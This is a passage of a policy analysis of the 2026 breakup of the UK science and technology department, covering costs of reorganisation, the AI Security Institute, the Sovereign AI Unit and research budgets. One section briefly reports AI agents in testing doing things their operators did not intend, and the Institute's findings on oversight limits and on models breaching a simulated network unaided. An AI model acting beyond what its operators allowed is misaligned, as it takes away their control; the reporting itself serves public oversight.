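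Hallas accepted part of this, telling City AM that the government seemed to be moving AI policy closer to the centre. He also praised Narayan, who "knows startups and the ecosystem better than anyone in government". But he called the abolition "clearly a bad thing" and asked whether dividing responsibility between three departments would make it harder to get things done. He said technology would have to compete for ministers' time in the business department, while digital policy would again sit alongside media, culture and sport.

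The Spectator was much less hopeful about Narayan. It called him "genuinely very talented" but said he had "been set up to fail", because ministers get things done in Whitehall only when they have a single department behind them. It compared ministers who merely attend Cabinet to Larry, the Downing Street cat, who is also in the room. Narayan's job covered the Cabinet Office and the business department but not DCMS, and the magazine pointed out that the centre of government also had an AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI. The comparison with Larry goes too far, since a minister without a department can achieve a good deal with the prime minister's support, but the minister then depends on that support continuing.

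The government had no good public answer to another criticism, which concerns GDS. Onwurah's committee had concluded before the breakup that "the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre, not DSIT", because every department and public body now depends on digital technology. Anderson made almost the same argument for moving AI to the centre. Yet the government sent GDS to DCMS, which has no more authority over other departments than DSIT had. Trendall writes that this surprised many onlookers, and Civil Service World's *Digital disruption* (2026), an opinion piece, called the demolition of DSIT "baffling" for anyone trying to improve public services through technology.

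The Cabinet Office is responsible for AI adoption in the public sector, while the teams that build the tools are in DCMS. The Spectator suggested that, under this split, someone who had trouble applying for a passport online would have to speak to Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, but anyone who wanted to put a chatbot in the Passport Office would need Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service. The example exaggerates, because the Home Office runs the Passport Office and would be involved either way.

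The magazine also objected to separating AI policy from the protection of young people online. It argued that the split "institutionalises the tension" between those who want AI for growth and those who worry about its effect on people's wellbeing, and that one accountable Cabinet minister should weigh the two. But a secretary of state who holds both briefs can settle the conflict in private, and may decide against child safety without anyone in Cabinet having argued for it. With two departments, the argument is more likely to reach the prime minister's office, though settling it will probably take longer.

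### Who wanted the change

Critics also questioned the motives behind the plan. City AM reported that it began in the Cabinet Office, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Johnson supported this account on the record, saying "it came from the cabinet secretary", who was Romeo. He said the 2024 transfer of digital teams to DSIT had taken a function away from the centre of government, and that the civil service had "always been a bit annoyed about that".

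The Spectator gave a different account, without citing sources. It reported that Nandy and Reynolds both wanted "some tech glamour" for their departments and haggled over DSIT, that Burnham settled on a compromise, and that Romeo then saw a chance to take control of AI policy. The Cabinet Office gains in both accounts, but they differ on who started the break-up.

The outcome does not fit neatly with either. If Cabinet Office officials had simply wanted their old teams back, they did badly, because GDS and the Incubator for AI went to DCMS. The Cabinet Office did gain AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which it had never held before. This looks more like a bargain between several parties than one party's plan, and a bargain would explain why GDS went to a department that did not match the government's own reasoning. None of this settles whether the new arrangement is a good one, since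 many sensible reorganisations have also suited the people who proposed them.

### The cost of reorganising

Some critics objected more to the work of reorganising than to the new structure. Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI, called the plan "a big mistake" because it would occupy the most senior science and technology officials when the subject needed their time. Onwurah also said it would take time and resources away from policy in fast-moving fields. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs were already warning that "vital issues" were being missed (Times Higher Education, *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*, 2026).

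The best evidence for this view is what happened to GDS after 2024, because it concerns some of the same teams. The committee's finding of "operational delays" is awkward for techUK and the Startup Coalition as well as for Burnham, since the department those two groups defended was the one enlarged by the 2024 transfer. The committee also blamed shifting priorities, and its finding does not separate their effect from that of the transfer.

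Supporters of the breakup can reply that a bad structure wastes time every year, while a reorganisation takes it up only once. They can add that the best time for a prime minister to make such a change is the first day in office. Onwurah's committee had considered a smaller change, moving GDS back to the Cabinet Office. It thought GDS belonged there but decided that recommending the move would be unrealistic "at this stage in the parliament". It instead asked the government to give GDS clear leadership where it was.

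Redwood objected to the change because he expected it to create extra posts and higher costs, with no one responsible for controlling them. He asked for a plan for the transfer, its cost and the name of the person in charge. He wrote that a company usually scraps a department to save money, whereas ministers wanted DSIT's work to continue elsewhere. Anderson had defended the change on grounds of coherence and growth and had not promised savings, so Redwood was judging it by an aim the government had not set. His request for a plan and a cost was still reasonable, and supporters of DSIT could have made it too.

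### The Commons committee's hearing

In August Onwurah said she expected her committee to examine the closure in the autumn, including how to coordinate science and technology without a dedicated department. It held a hearing on 15 September. The Commons was due to approve a new Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee the day before, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). Onwurah's committee would become the Science and Technology Committee and formally cover only the Government Office for Science, as it had before 2023, so the MPs with the most experience of DSIT's work would lose formal responsibility for most of it.

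The committee's notice of the hearing, which shares the title *Machinery of Government changes* with the government's fact sheet, lists six witnesses in three pairs:

| Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| How government works | Alex Thomas, Institute for Government; Simon Kaye, Re:State, another think tank |
| Science and research | Sir Paul Nurse, Royal Society; Alicia Greated, Campaign for Science and Engineering |
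| AI and start-ups | Laura Gilbert, Tony Blair Institute; Dom Hallas, Startup Coalition |

MPs planned to ask what the split would mean for each area of DSIT's work, and expected to cover AI policy, the new AI Taskforce and the possible effects on UKRI. Several witnesses already had links to the subject. Hallas had signed the letter to Burnham, Lord Clement-Jones had cited Nurse's concerns in the Lords, and Thomas's institute had published Dunlop's criticism of the closure. Gilbert used to run the Incubator for AI.

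No minister or serving official was on the list. The three secretaries of state who had inherited DSIT's work had set out the government's case a week earlier, in a joint letter of 8 September. The committee published that letter and the transcripts of all three panels, but it held the session outside any formal inquiry, and its publications page lists no report.

### The points in dispute

Much of the disagreement is a matter of judgement, such as how much a department's name impresses investors. But the two sides also differ on three questions of fact.

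One question is how much time would be lost by breaking up the department, and in particular whether it would slow the work of the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Fund.

Another is whether the money for science and AI was secure, and whether the government had decided what to spend it on.

The last issue is who was responsible for AI, and whether Narayan, who did not run a department, could answer for work that the government had split among three departments.

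## Whether the transfer slowed the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit

Lord Tarassenko estimated that a reorganisation takes about 12 months, which he compared with three generations of AI models. Research on earlier reorganisations broadly supports his estimate, and the AI Security Institute's measurements make the comparison reasonable. But departments slow down rather than stop during a reorganisation, so the two figures together exaggerate how much the Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit were likely to lose.

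### How a transfer works

A prime minister can give a minister new duties in an afternoon. In law, "the Secretary of State" is a single office that several people hold at once, so any of them can usually use a power that an Act of Parliament gives to that office. A new department can therefore start work before it fully exists in law.

The legal change comes after the work has moved, through an order that the King makes on the advice of the Privy Council. The nearest example is the order that followed Sunak's reorganisation of February 2023, *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023). The King made it on 4 April, ministers laid it before Parliament on 13 April, and it came into force on 3 May, almost three months after Sunak had announced DSIT. Under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975, it made the new secretaries of state legal persons, able to own property and sign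 contracts. Its definitions cover duties that ministers had taken on before the King made the order.

Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. On 21 July, the Privy Council (2026) recorded Jonathan Reynolds's new title with "Business and Trade" in brackets after it, which probably means that he still legally held the old office. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, gives no dates for the transfers. An order on the 2023 timetable would have taken effect in mid-October.

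The AI Security Institute needs little of this legal work because it is a directorate within a department, not a separate legal body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it also has no statutory power to make companies hand over their models, so there is no such power to transfer. Any shares or agreements that the Sovereign AI Unit held in the science secretary's name would need a new legal owner.

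Moving the staff usually takes longer than moving the powers. An Institute for Government explainer lists the upfront costs as new computer and personnel systems, communications and office space. Later costs include lower productivity and bringing different groups' salaries into line. Whitehall departments have different contracts and use their computer systems differently, which adds to the expense.

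Since 2023, DSIT had shared a corporate service with the energy department. The service handled both departments' buildings, security and digital services, and some of their finance and personnel work (Dunton, 2025). Staff moving to the Cabinet Office or the business department (BIST) would eventually have to leave that service too. The blogger daverog argues in *When moving the machinery of government, watch out for the technology spaghetti* that the cost of tying departments together and pulling them apart is already high and still rising.

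The Institute was also joining a department in the middle of a reorganisation. According to the fact sheet, the Cabinet Office was handing several units to other departments and moving services that new arrivals depend on (recruitment, pensions, shared services and security vetting) to a new arm's-length OneGov Delivery Agency. The Sovereign AI Unit joined a more settled department, because BIST is the old business department with a new name and more work.

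### What research on earlier reorganisations found

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost of creating a department comes from the Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments*, written by Tim Durrant and Gemma Tetlow in 2019. It puts the direct cost at £15 million or more and adds the cost of lost productivity. According to Dunton, the productivity estimate assumes that a fifth of the staff are 20% less productive for 10 months. A department of 1,000 people would lose about 33 years of one person's work, or 4% of its normal output over those 10 months.

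Reports differ on the total cost. *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019) treats £34 million as the total, made up of £15 million in direct costs and £19 million in lost productivity. But the passage that daverog quotes from the Institute for Government puts lost productivity alone at up to £34 million, "on top" of the £15 million, for a total of up to £49 million. Both estimates are for a new department or a medium-sized merger. Burnham instead divided one department among three existing ones, which avoids the cost of setting up a new department but requires three departments to absorb new staff.

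These are estimates, because departments generally do not track the costs or benefits of a reorganisation. *Reorganising government*, by the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, found that this makes it impossible to tell whether a reorganisation was good value. The TaxPayers' Alliance's *Changing the machinery of Government* reports that the Audit Office did once calculate a total, of £780 million for reorganisations between 2005 and 2009. The Alliance, which campaigns for lower public spending, says this figure leaves out any savings, though the auditors had found little evidence of measurable benefits.

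The merger of the Foreign Office with the Department for International Development in 2020 is the best-documented recent case. Dunton reports that the merger took more than two years and cost at least £24.7 million, not counting disruption, lost morale or a new personnel and finance system. Computer problems hampered the new department's response to the fall of Kabul and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Annual staff turnover at Grade 6, a senior management grade, rose from 5.3% to 10.4% between 2019-20 and 2022-23. The National Audit Office concluded that the original plan was too ambitious, and advises departments to allow several years for integration.

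Aligning pay can take even longer. The universities and skills department, which took over science policy in 2007, closed in 2009 before officials had finished aligning its staff's pay and conditions. Dave Penman, who leads the senior civil servants' union, told Dunton that the resulting problems "took years to resolve" because the Treasury provided no extra money.

Short notice makes this harder. The Institute for Government found in an earlier study that governments often announced such changes with little warning and usually managed them badly. According to a summary of the study published by the LSE, the Department of Energy and Climate Change was reportedly created overnight. Burnham's plan had been public for three days when he took office.

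Tarassenko's 12 months is therefore a fair estimate, though it may be too low for complete integration. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* says the drop in productivity lasts "ten months or more". The Independent quotes the Institute for Government's warning that a new department "will not be running at full capacity for months, if not years". But affected officials would still do most of their work. On the think tank's assumptions, each loses a fifth of 10 months' work, which is two months.

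A small technical body could lose more than that if important people left. Penman thought so many aid officials left after the 2020 merger partly because other employers wanted them. AI researchers are in even greater demand, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the Institute has recruited them on lower salaries than private companies offer.

The same research gives some support to moving AI policy, as distinct from breaking up DSIT. Durrant generally favours fewer reorganisations. But he told Dunton that the failure of the department set up to manage Brexit showed that anything "big" that "affects all of government" should be run from the centre. That argument supports the Institute's new home more than the Unit's.

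### Three generations of models in a year

Tarassenko's other figure depends on what counts as a generation. Version numbers are a poor guide because companies choose their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra span one change of generation if only a new first digit counts, or two if every new model does.

Measured ability is a better test of Tarassenko's figure of three generations a year. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) cited tests that the Institute had published in May. They showed that the length of cyber task that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. (Researchers usually define a task's length as the time a skilled person would need for it.) At that rate, the length doubles 2.4 times a year, a roughly fivefold increase. Three doublings a year would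 mean one every four months. The most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend, so Tarassenko's figure is reasonable if a generation means a doubling.

The Institute has also compared leading closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Delay therefore matters more for the Institute than for most public bodies. If it took a year longer to find a dangerous ability in a company's model, the same ability would probably already be available in an open-weight model, which no company could withdraw.

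The likely delay was much shorter than a year. An affected official loses two months' work, which is less than half of the five-month doubling time. Tarassenko was right that 12 months is a very long time in AI, but his comparison would measure the damage only if the Institute had stopped working for the whole year.

### The AI Taskforce

The government moved faster on its new AI Taskforce than on most of the reorganisation. Lord Vallance was chair within days, and Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported on 10 August that Ollie Ilott would lead it. *AI to power change at the heart of government* said the taskforce would sit with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

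Public Sector Executive's *UK puts AI at the heart of government with new taskforce* says that the AI Taskforce reports to Romeo, the cabinet secretary, and to Narayan. The government hoped to repeat the success of the Vaccine Taskforce, a small team that answered directly to the prime minister during the Covid-19 pandemic. The comparison is hopeful, because the AI Taskforce has a much less definite job. It has to speed up the use of AI across government, improve public services and help the economy grow, whereas anyone could see whether the earlier taskforce had obtained vaccines.

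Ilott's appointment probably reduced the disruption to the Institute. His official DSIT biography, the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, describes him as a founding director of the Institute. From August 2025 he was the senior DSIT official responsible for it and for AI opportunities, so someone at the centre of government already knew its work and staff. But he was also setting up a new team while the Institute was changing departments, which must have limited the time he could give it.

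### The Institute from July to December

Neither Liz Kendall nor the MPs mentioned the Institute when she gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 July, so her evidence is a poor baseline for judging whether the transfer slowed it. The Institute's leadership had already changed considerably before the department was broken up. When Ilott was promoted in 2025, the Institute hired Adam Beaumont, a former AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

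The transfer changed the Institute's department more than its access to the prime minister, because the Institute already had a direct link to No 10. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 while keeping her job at the Institute. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, she reported directly to the prime minister and the science secretary.

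Leung gave up both full-time roles at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances, and she stayed on as the Institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the taskforce. Losing her as a full-time technical leader probably mattered to the Institute, but it is not evidence that the transfer drove people out. By the end of November the Institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

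A separate problem interrupted the Institute's work that summer. Narayan's September statement described several incidents, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute, in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had done things their operators did not intend. All happened during testing or development, and the Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. After discovering its own incident, the Institute stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. It then began tightening its limits on internet access and monitoring its tests in real time.

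The pause makes it harder to measure any delay caused by the reorganisation, because either could explain any fall in the number of tests the Institute completed between June and August. The incident does show that the Institute could investigate itself and report publicly within seven weeks of the announcement that it would move.

The formal transfer is difficult to date. Narayan made his September statement as a Cabinet Office minister, and the Cabinet Office announced Leung's new role, so the department was evidently speaking for the Institute by then. But on 30 November the Institute's website still described it as part of DSIT. The outdated page is weak evidence about the transfer as a whole, though it suggests that some of the practical work of moving was unfinished after four months.

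The Institute's funding increased during this period. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it on 24 October. This can pay for more researchers and computing power, but it cannot quickly replace the time existing staff spend on new contracts and computer systems.

On 30 November, Burnham read parts of a letter from the Institute's directors to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. The directors had sent him the letter the day before, and the Institute published it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by de Zoete and Burnikell. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability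 to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham then gave the Institute more to do. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the Institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent tests of their models.

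The next day the Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports its tests of the two OpenAI models. In every completed run, under conditions that favoured the attacker, both models broke into a simulated company network without human help, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done.

The December tests are much better evidence of how the Institute was working after the move than a research paper published in September, which could rest on experiments from the spring. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra only in November, so the Institute must have tested the model and written up the results while it was changing departments. The letter also covered AI companies' use of AI to build their next models, a subject on which Burnham said the outlook had changed in recent months.

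Those two documents make a serious breakdown in the Institute's work very unlikely. They do not rule out a smaller slowdown, since nobody can observe what the Institute would have done if Burnham had left it in DSIT. Staff may have protected urgent work on new models and let longer projects slip, in which case the missing research might not be noticed until well into 2027.

Losing early access to AI models may be a greater risk to the Institute's pace than the transfer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the Institute "highly effective" but warn that this access, which depends on the goodwill of AI companies, has been under threat. If a company stopped sharing its models before release, the Institute's tests would be delayed whichever department ran it.

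### The Sovereign AI Unit from July to December

Kendall's July evidence is more useful for the Sovereign AI Unit. She named its £500 million fund first among her achievements, together with a separate £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, and described both as part of a "decisive shift" over the previous six months towards backing British AI companies. She told MPs that the fund was meant to back new foundational models, meaning general-purpose models on which other products can run. She did not say how many companies it had backed or how much it had spent, so her evidence gives a baseline for its budget but not for how quickly it was investing.

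By October, HM Treasury had announced a further £60 million for the fund, adding 12% to Kendall's figure, to help it invest directly in promising British companies and expand into a new area. Ministers clearly still wanted the fund three months after the breakup, but the extra money does not show whether its staff were making decisions on time.

A deal the Unit announced in September would probably have begun under Kendall, because a public investor commonly takes months to find a company, examine its technology and accounts, negotiate terms and obtain approval. The effect of the transfer would show up first in deals that began after 21 July. The best way to measure it would be to compare the time between a company's first approach and the Unit's decision before and after that date.

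Delay also affects the fund differently from the Institute, which can still publish its findings when it tests a model late. A start-up that waits three extra months for an answer from the fund may run out of cash or accept a foreign investor's offer, leaving the fund with no deal to announce.

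## Whether the money for science and AI was secured, and what it was for

The £9.22 billion that Baroness Anderson promised for UKRI was an existing budget. DSIT (2025) published it on 30 October 2025, nearly nine months before the Lords question, in a table of research plans up to 2029/30. Anderson's answer to Lord Krebs therefore confirmed that budget and added no money to it. Her assurance still had some value, because a new prime minister who was breaking up the department could have reopened its budget too.

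| Financial year | UKRI allocation | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £8,811 million | |
| 2026/27 | £9,220 million | +4.6% |
| 2027/28 | £9,589 million | +4.0% |
| 2028/29 | £9,791 million | +2.1% |
| 2029/30 | £9,986 million | +2.0% |

The last four years add up to £38.6 billion. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior DSIT minister, gave that total in a February 2026 written answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2026). The 4.6% rise was above inflation, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* (2025). That percentage probably slightly overstates the increase in UKRI's budget, because the 2025/26 figure leaves out a few programmes that DSIT managed itself. DSIT called its figures a "guide" and kept the freedom to move money between years or away from disappointing research.

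The wider settlement was less generous than ministers made it sound. It gives £86 billion to research across government over four years. Wellcome, a foundation that funds health research, reports in *Spending review 2025* that the annual budget rises from £20.4 billion in 2025/26 to £22.6 billion at the end of the period. That is an increase of about 2.6% a year before adjusting for inflation, which Wellcome did not consider ambitious.

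Anderson's assurance covered one year, of which nearly four months had already passed. The three later years account for three-quarters of the £38.6 billion.

### How the budget changes departments

Parliament votes money to each department one year at a time, based on documents called estimates. MPs normally approve the main estimates by July and supplementary estimates, which adjust them, by the end of March. When work moves between departments during the year, the supplementary estimates lower one department's total and raise the other's by the same amount. MPs would therefore normally vote on moving UKRI's money to the business department (BIST) in early 2027, months after ministers had moved the work.

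DSIT's last supplementary memorandum, which explains its estimate to MPs, put its capital budget for 2025-26 at £14,486.3 million, including £9,243.4 million for UKRI. That UKRI figure is not comparable with the £9,220 million for the following year. According to the copy on the UK Parliament website, the memorandum's capital figures include financial transactions, such as loans, that do not count as research spending.

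The same memorandum shows why dividing DSIT's budget is more complicated than moving UKRI. It has separate lines for government digital work and for Building Digital UK, the broadband programme, both of which probably now belong with the culture department. The AI Security Institute's £60 million a year has to go to the Cabinet Office. The government was still negotiating some of these transfers at the end of October, according to *The Budget* (Coe, 2026), a report for the research policy news service Research Agenda.

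MPs can use the estimates to check that money taken from one department has reached another, but not to secure UKRI's budget for 2028 or 2029. Those years depend on a spending review, an agreement between the Treasury and departments that the Treasury can change, as it did in 2026.

### The funding reforms already under way

UKRI was already changing how it allocated money when ministers moved it. In April 2026 it began distributing most of its budget by purpose, using the three "buckets" that Anderson mentioned and a fourth to support them, according to UKRI's *2026 budget allocations*. The University of Cambridge's *UKRI Unveils Record £38.6 Billion Investment Plan with New 'Bucket' Funding Model* puts curiosity-driven research at £14.5 billion over four years. UKRI allocated £8 billion to government and societal priorities and £7 billion to support for innovative companies, leaving about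 £9.1 billion of the £38.6 billion total for everything else.

UKRI called this the most significant change to its funding since it was founded, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*. Some fields gained substantially. For example, UKRI raised annual funding for quantum technologies research from £84 million to £118 million.

Funding was tighter for physics and astronomy. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the part of UKRI that pays for telescopes, particle physics and large laboratories, has a flat budget for the whole period while its energy bills and international subscriptions rise. MPs pressed Liz Kendall on this in July in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). One MP cited research in which 74% of 457 early-career researchers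 in particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics were actively considering leaving the UK. Kendall replied that the council's budget "as a whole" was not being cut. Her permanent secretary, Emran Mian, said more plainly that with a flat budget and rising costs the council had to make choices.

Krebs's worry about basic science makes sense against this background. By 10 September, peers were asking about UKRI's withdrawal of funding from the Jodrell Bank Observatory, as Hansard's *Jodrell Bank Observatory* (2026) records. Anderson's £9.22 billion did not protect the observatory, and ministers hold that such decisions belong to UKRI. Kendall told MPs that politicians set the broad framework and UKRI chooses what to fund within it.

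Ben Johnson, the former DSIT adviser, had good reason to expect "policy flux" after the breakup. Times Higher Education wrote that the government had closed the department "midway through major reforms to research funding". Kendall and Lord Vallance, the ministers who had overseen those reforms, both left in the same week. UKRI had been working under the new system for less than four months and now had to carry it through for new ministers, who might want something else.

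The new ministers have changed less than Johnson feared. Chris McDonald, who succeeded Vallance as science minister, told university leaders in September that he would build on his predecessor's work. Salmon (2026), in *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities*, reported that he also called competitions for grants "essentially a value-destroying activity" and wanted government to give research a clearer direction. McDonald quoted Burnham as wanting to "put science in the service of industry".

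A month later Burnham promised that UKRI would put £1 billion over four years into clusters of research and business that could lead the world. *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?* (Salmon, 2026) reports that McDonald told a Commons hearing on 21 October that UKRI would find the money by reprioritising, so it was not new. He said it would "clearly" not come from discovery research, which is a firmer assurance on basic science than Anderson gave Krebs. It therefore has to come mainly from the £15 billion for government priorities and innovative companies. That means redirecting about a fifteenth of those two buckets within a year of UKRI setting them up, which is a real change of direction for some programmes but well short of a redesign.

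### Defence and the October Budget

The threat to the total came from defence spending and predated Burnham's government. A funding explainer published with the Defence Investment Plan on 30 June 2026 required all departments to cut their capital budgets by 1% over four years, to save £4 billion. It left another £4.7 billion of savings for the autumn. Anderson did not mention the plan when she reassured Krebs three weeks later.

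Government accounts treat research as capital spending, so cutting capital budgets directly affects science funding. DSIT was unusually exposed to such cuts. According to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), its four-year settlement was £65 billion, including £63 billion in capital and £58.5 billion for research.

Departments were slow to explain how they would find the savings. When an MP asked the work and pensions department whether it had to contribute, a minister replied that the Ministry of Defence and the Treasury would provide any further information "in due course", as UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) records. Jonathan Reynolds was more open, saying in mid-October that part of the defence money had to come from the former DSIT budget.

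In his Budget on 28 October, John Healey, the chancellor, cut departmental capital budgets by a further 1% from 2027-28 to 2029-30. Coe estimates that the two cuts will cost BIST around £1 billion. BIST has a capital allocation of £62 billion over four years, so a 1% cut across all four years is £620 million, and a 1% cut across the last three is roughly another £465 million.

If BIST spread the cuts evenly, UKRI would lose about £680 million, or a little under 2% of its £38.6 billion. If UKRI took all the cuts, it would lose nearly 3%. In either case its budget for 2029/30 would remain above £9.22 billion in cash, but would have grown only 1.6% to 2% a year, which ordinary inflation could cancel out. By the end of October, BIST had not decided how to share out the cuts. It has limited room to protect UKRI, because the next largest item in DSIT's research plans was £8.7 billion for European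 programmes, much of which depends on international agreements.

Alicia Greated of the Campaign for Science and Engineering welcomed the Budget for making no more large changes to research funding. But she feared that departments would find research easier to cut than big construction projects. She asked for oversight so that research did not become "a sacrificial lamb", according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK budget 2026*. Sir Andrew Morris of the Academy of Medical Sciences expected a tight spending review in 2027.

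The breakup caused none of this. Alexandra Jones, a director general at BIST, told the October hearing that the reorganisation had not changed the research budget or how UKRI's money was allocated, and that every department was contributing to defence. DSIT would have faced the same 1% cut in June whether or not it survived until October. A separate science secretary might have argued harder against the second cut, but that is a guess, and DSIT had not avoided the first one.

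The AI Security Institute's funding improved after the move. DSIT had planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26, which was enough only to "maintain current operations". The extra £120 million in October equals half the total planned for those four years. The increase is probably due more to recent advances in AI than to the Institute's change of department.

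### Lord Dixon's figures

Lord Dixon compared company spending with Britain's but did not say how much the UK spends. If the leading companies spend £500 billion in a year and the UK spends 0.3% of that, the UK spends £1.5 billion.

Published spending plans support his figure for the companies. Fortune (2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, or about £550 billion at $1.35 to the pound. This total covers all four companies' capital spending worldwide, including Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI, but excludes salaries and other running costs.

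The British figure is harder to confirm. Dixon spoke of "our spending as a country", which could include private investment, but £1.5 billion is plausible only as public spending. The main programmes that ministers have announced for AI are these:

| Programme | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardware plan | £1.1 billion | Support for British AI hardware |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £560 million | The original £500 million and £60 million added in October |
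| AI Security Institute | £360 million | £240 million for 2026/27 to 2029/30, and £120 million added in October |
| Biosecurity and cyber programmes | £295 million | October money, including £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures |

They come to about £2.3 billion. Spread over four years, that is less than £600 million a year, or about 0.1% of what the four companies plan to spend. The table leaves out AI research that UKRI pays for through grants, military AI and the cost of using AI in public services. The £3 billion programme for AI in government that John Redwood asked about would alone close most of the gap between 0.1% and Dixon's 0.3% if ministers spent it over the same period. Dixon's figure is therefore believable if he counted broadly, but too high if he meant only the programmes that support the AI industry.

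The difference does not affect his argument, because even £1.5 billion is about what the four companies plan to spend in a single day. Moving money between departments cannot close that gap, since the whole public research budget, for all subjects, is only about 4% of the companies' total.

But the comparison is less useful for deciding what Britain should do. The companies spend most of their money on data centres and the chips inside them, and a country can host data centres without its government paying for them. Dixon's five areas of AI (people, chips, models, infrastructure and deployment) also differ greatly in cost. A few hundred million pounds would add little to data centre construction, but it could train many researchers.

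### The case for choosing and the case for breadth

The argument for specialising is that money spread thinly buys too little of anything. UKRI has adopted this view for research in general, and promises "fewer activities, delivered with greater focus" in its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. McDonald favours fewer, longer awards and more specialised universities that collaborate. Kendall described the government's £2 billion for quantum technology as a "big bet". The argument is stronger for AI, because a company whose model is slightly weaker than its rivals' may find few customers for it.

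Ministers also argue for breadth on security grounds. In HM Treasury's October announcement of the new AI money, Narayan said that Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". If Britain led in using AI but bought every chip and model from abroad, a foreign government or company could cut off the supply. Specialising is safest for a country that can rely on its suppliers, and ministers have become less sure that Britain can.

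Fields of research also depend on one another in ways that are hard to see in advance. For example, Kendall told MPs that Britain "desperately" needed physicists for its quantum programme, while defending a flat budget that physicists feared would drive young researchers away. If the government neglects physics, it may not find the people it needs for that programme.

The security argument does not justify trying to lead in all five areas, however. Britain could protect itself by having some capacity in each, or by being so good at one that other countries need Britain in return. Either would cost much less than leading in all five, which Dixon's figures rule out.

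Anderson's answers on 21 July fit the case for specialisation and the case for breadth equally well. She told Dixon that technology would fuel growth, but supporters of both approaches say theirs would produce growth. The eight priority sectors she mentioned to another peer are mostly industries that use AI, such as financial services, whereas Dixon had asked which parts of AI itself Britain should try to supply. Promising AI to all eight is also closer to breadth than to specialisation.

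### What the government has chosen since July

The priorities that Anderson expected "in the coming days" took about three months to appear. The October package funds most of the items on Dixon's list. It includes chip design in Edinburgh, a centre in Manchester to develop talent, more investment in British AI companies, and AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The spending still suggests a preference for security. HM Treasury listed four AI security programmes worth a total of £415 million, compared with an additional £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. The largest is a £165 million biosecurity initiative, with a laboratory that will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The money builds on the advantage Britain already had in testing AI for dangers, through the AI Security Institute. Security was not one of Dixon's five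 areas, but it is the closest the government has come to choosing a specialism. Ministers have not presented it as one, or named an area in which Britain will stop trying to lead.

On research in general, Burnham has promised both to concentrate funding and to spread it widely. According to Research Agenda's *Burnham sets “national goal” to be the world’s leading innovation nation* (2026), his £1 billion is for clusters with the potential to be "truly world-leading", but in the same speech he wanted a "globally significant cluster in every region and nation". Split equally among the nine English regions and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the money would give each about £21 million a year, which is unlikely to create a world leader anywhere.

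McDonald leaned towards concentrating the funding when MPs questioned him. He said areas with mayors would get no priority, and that some places would discover their cluster was less significant than they had thought. The Budget then renamed the £1 billion as UKRI's "big bets" and tied it to the industrial strategy's sectors. Coe expects UKRI to meet the promise partly by relabelling programmes it had already planned.

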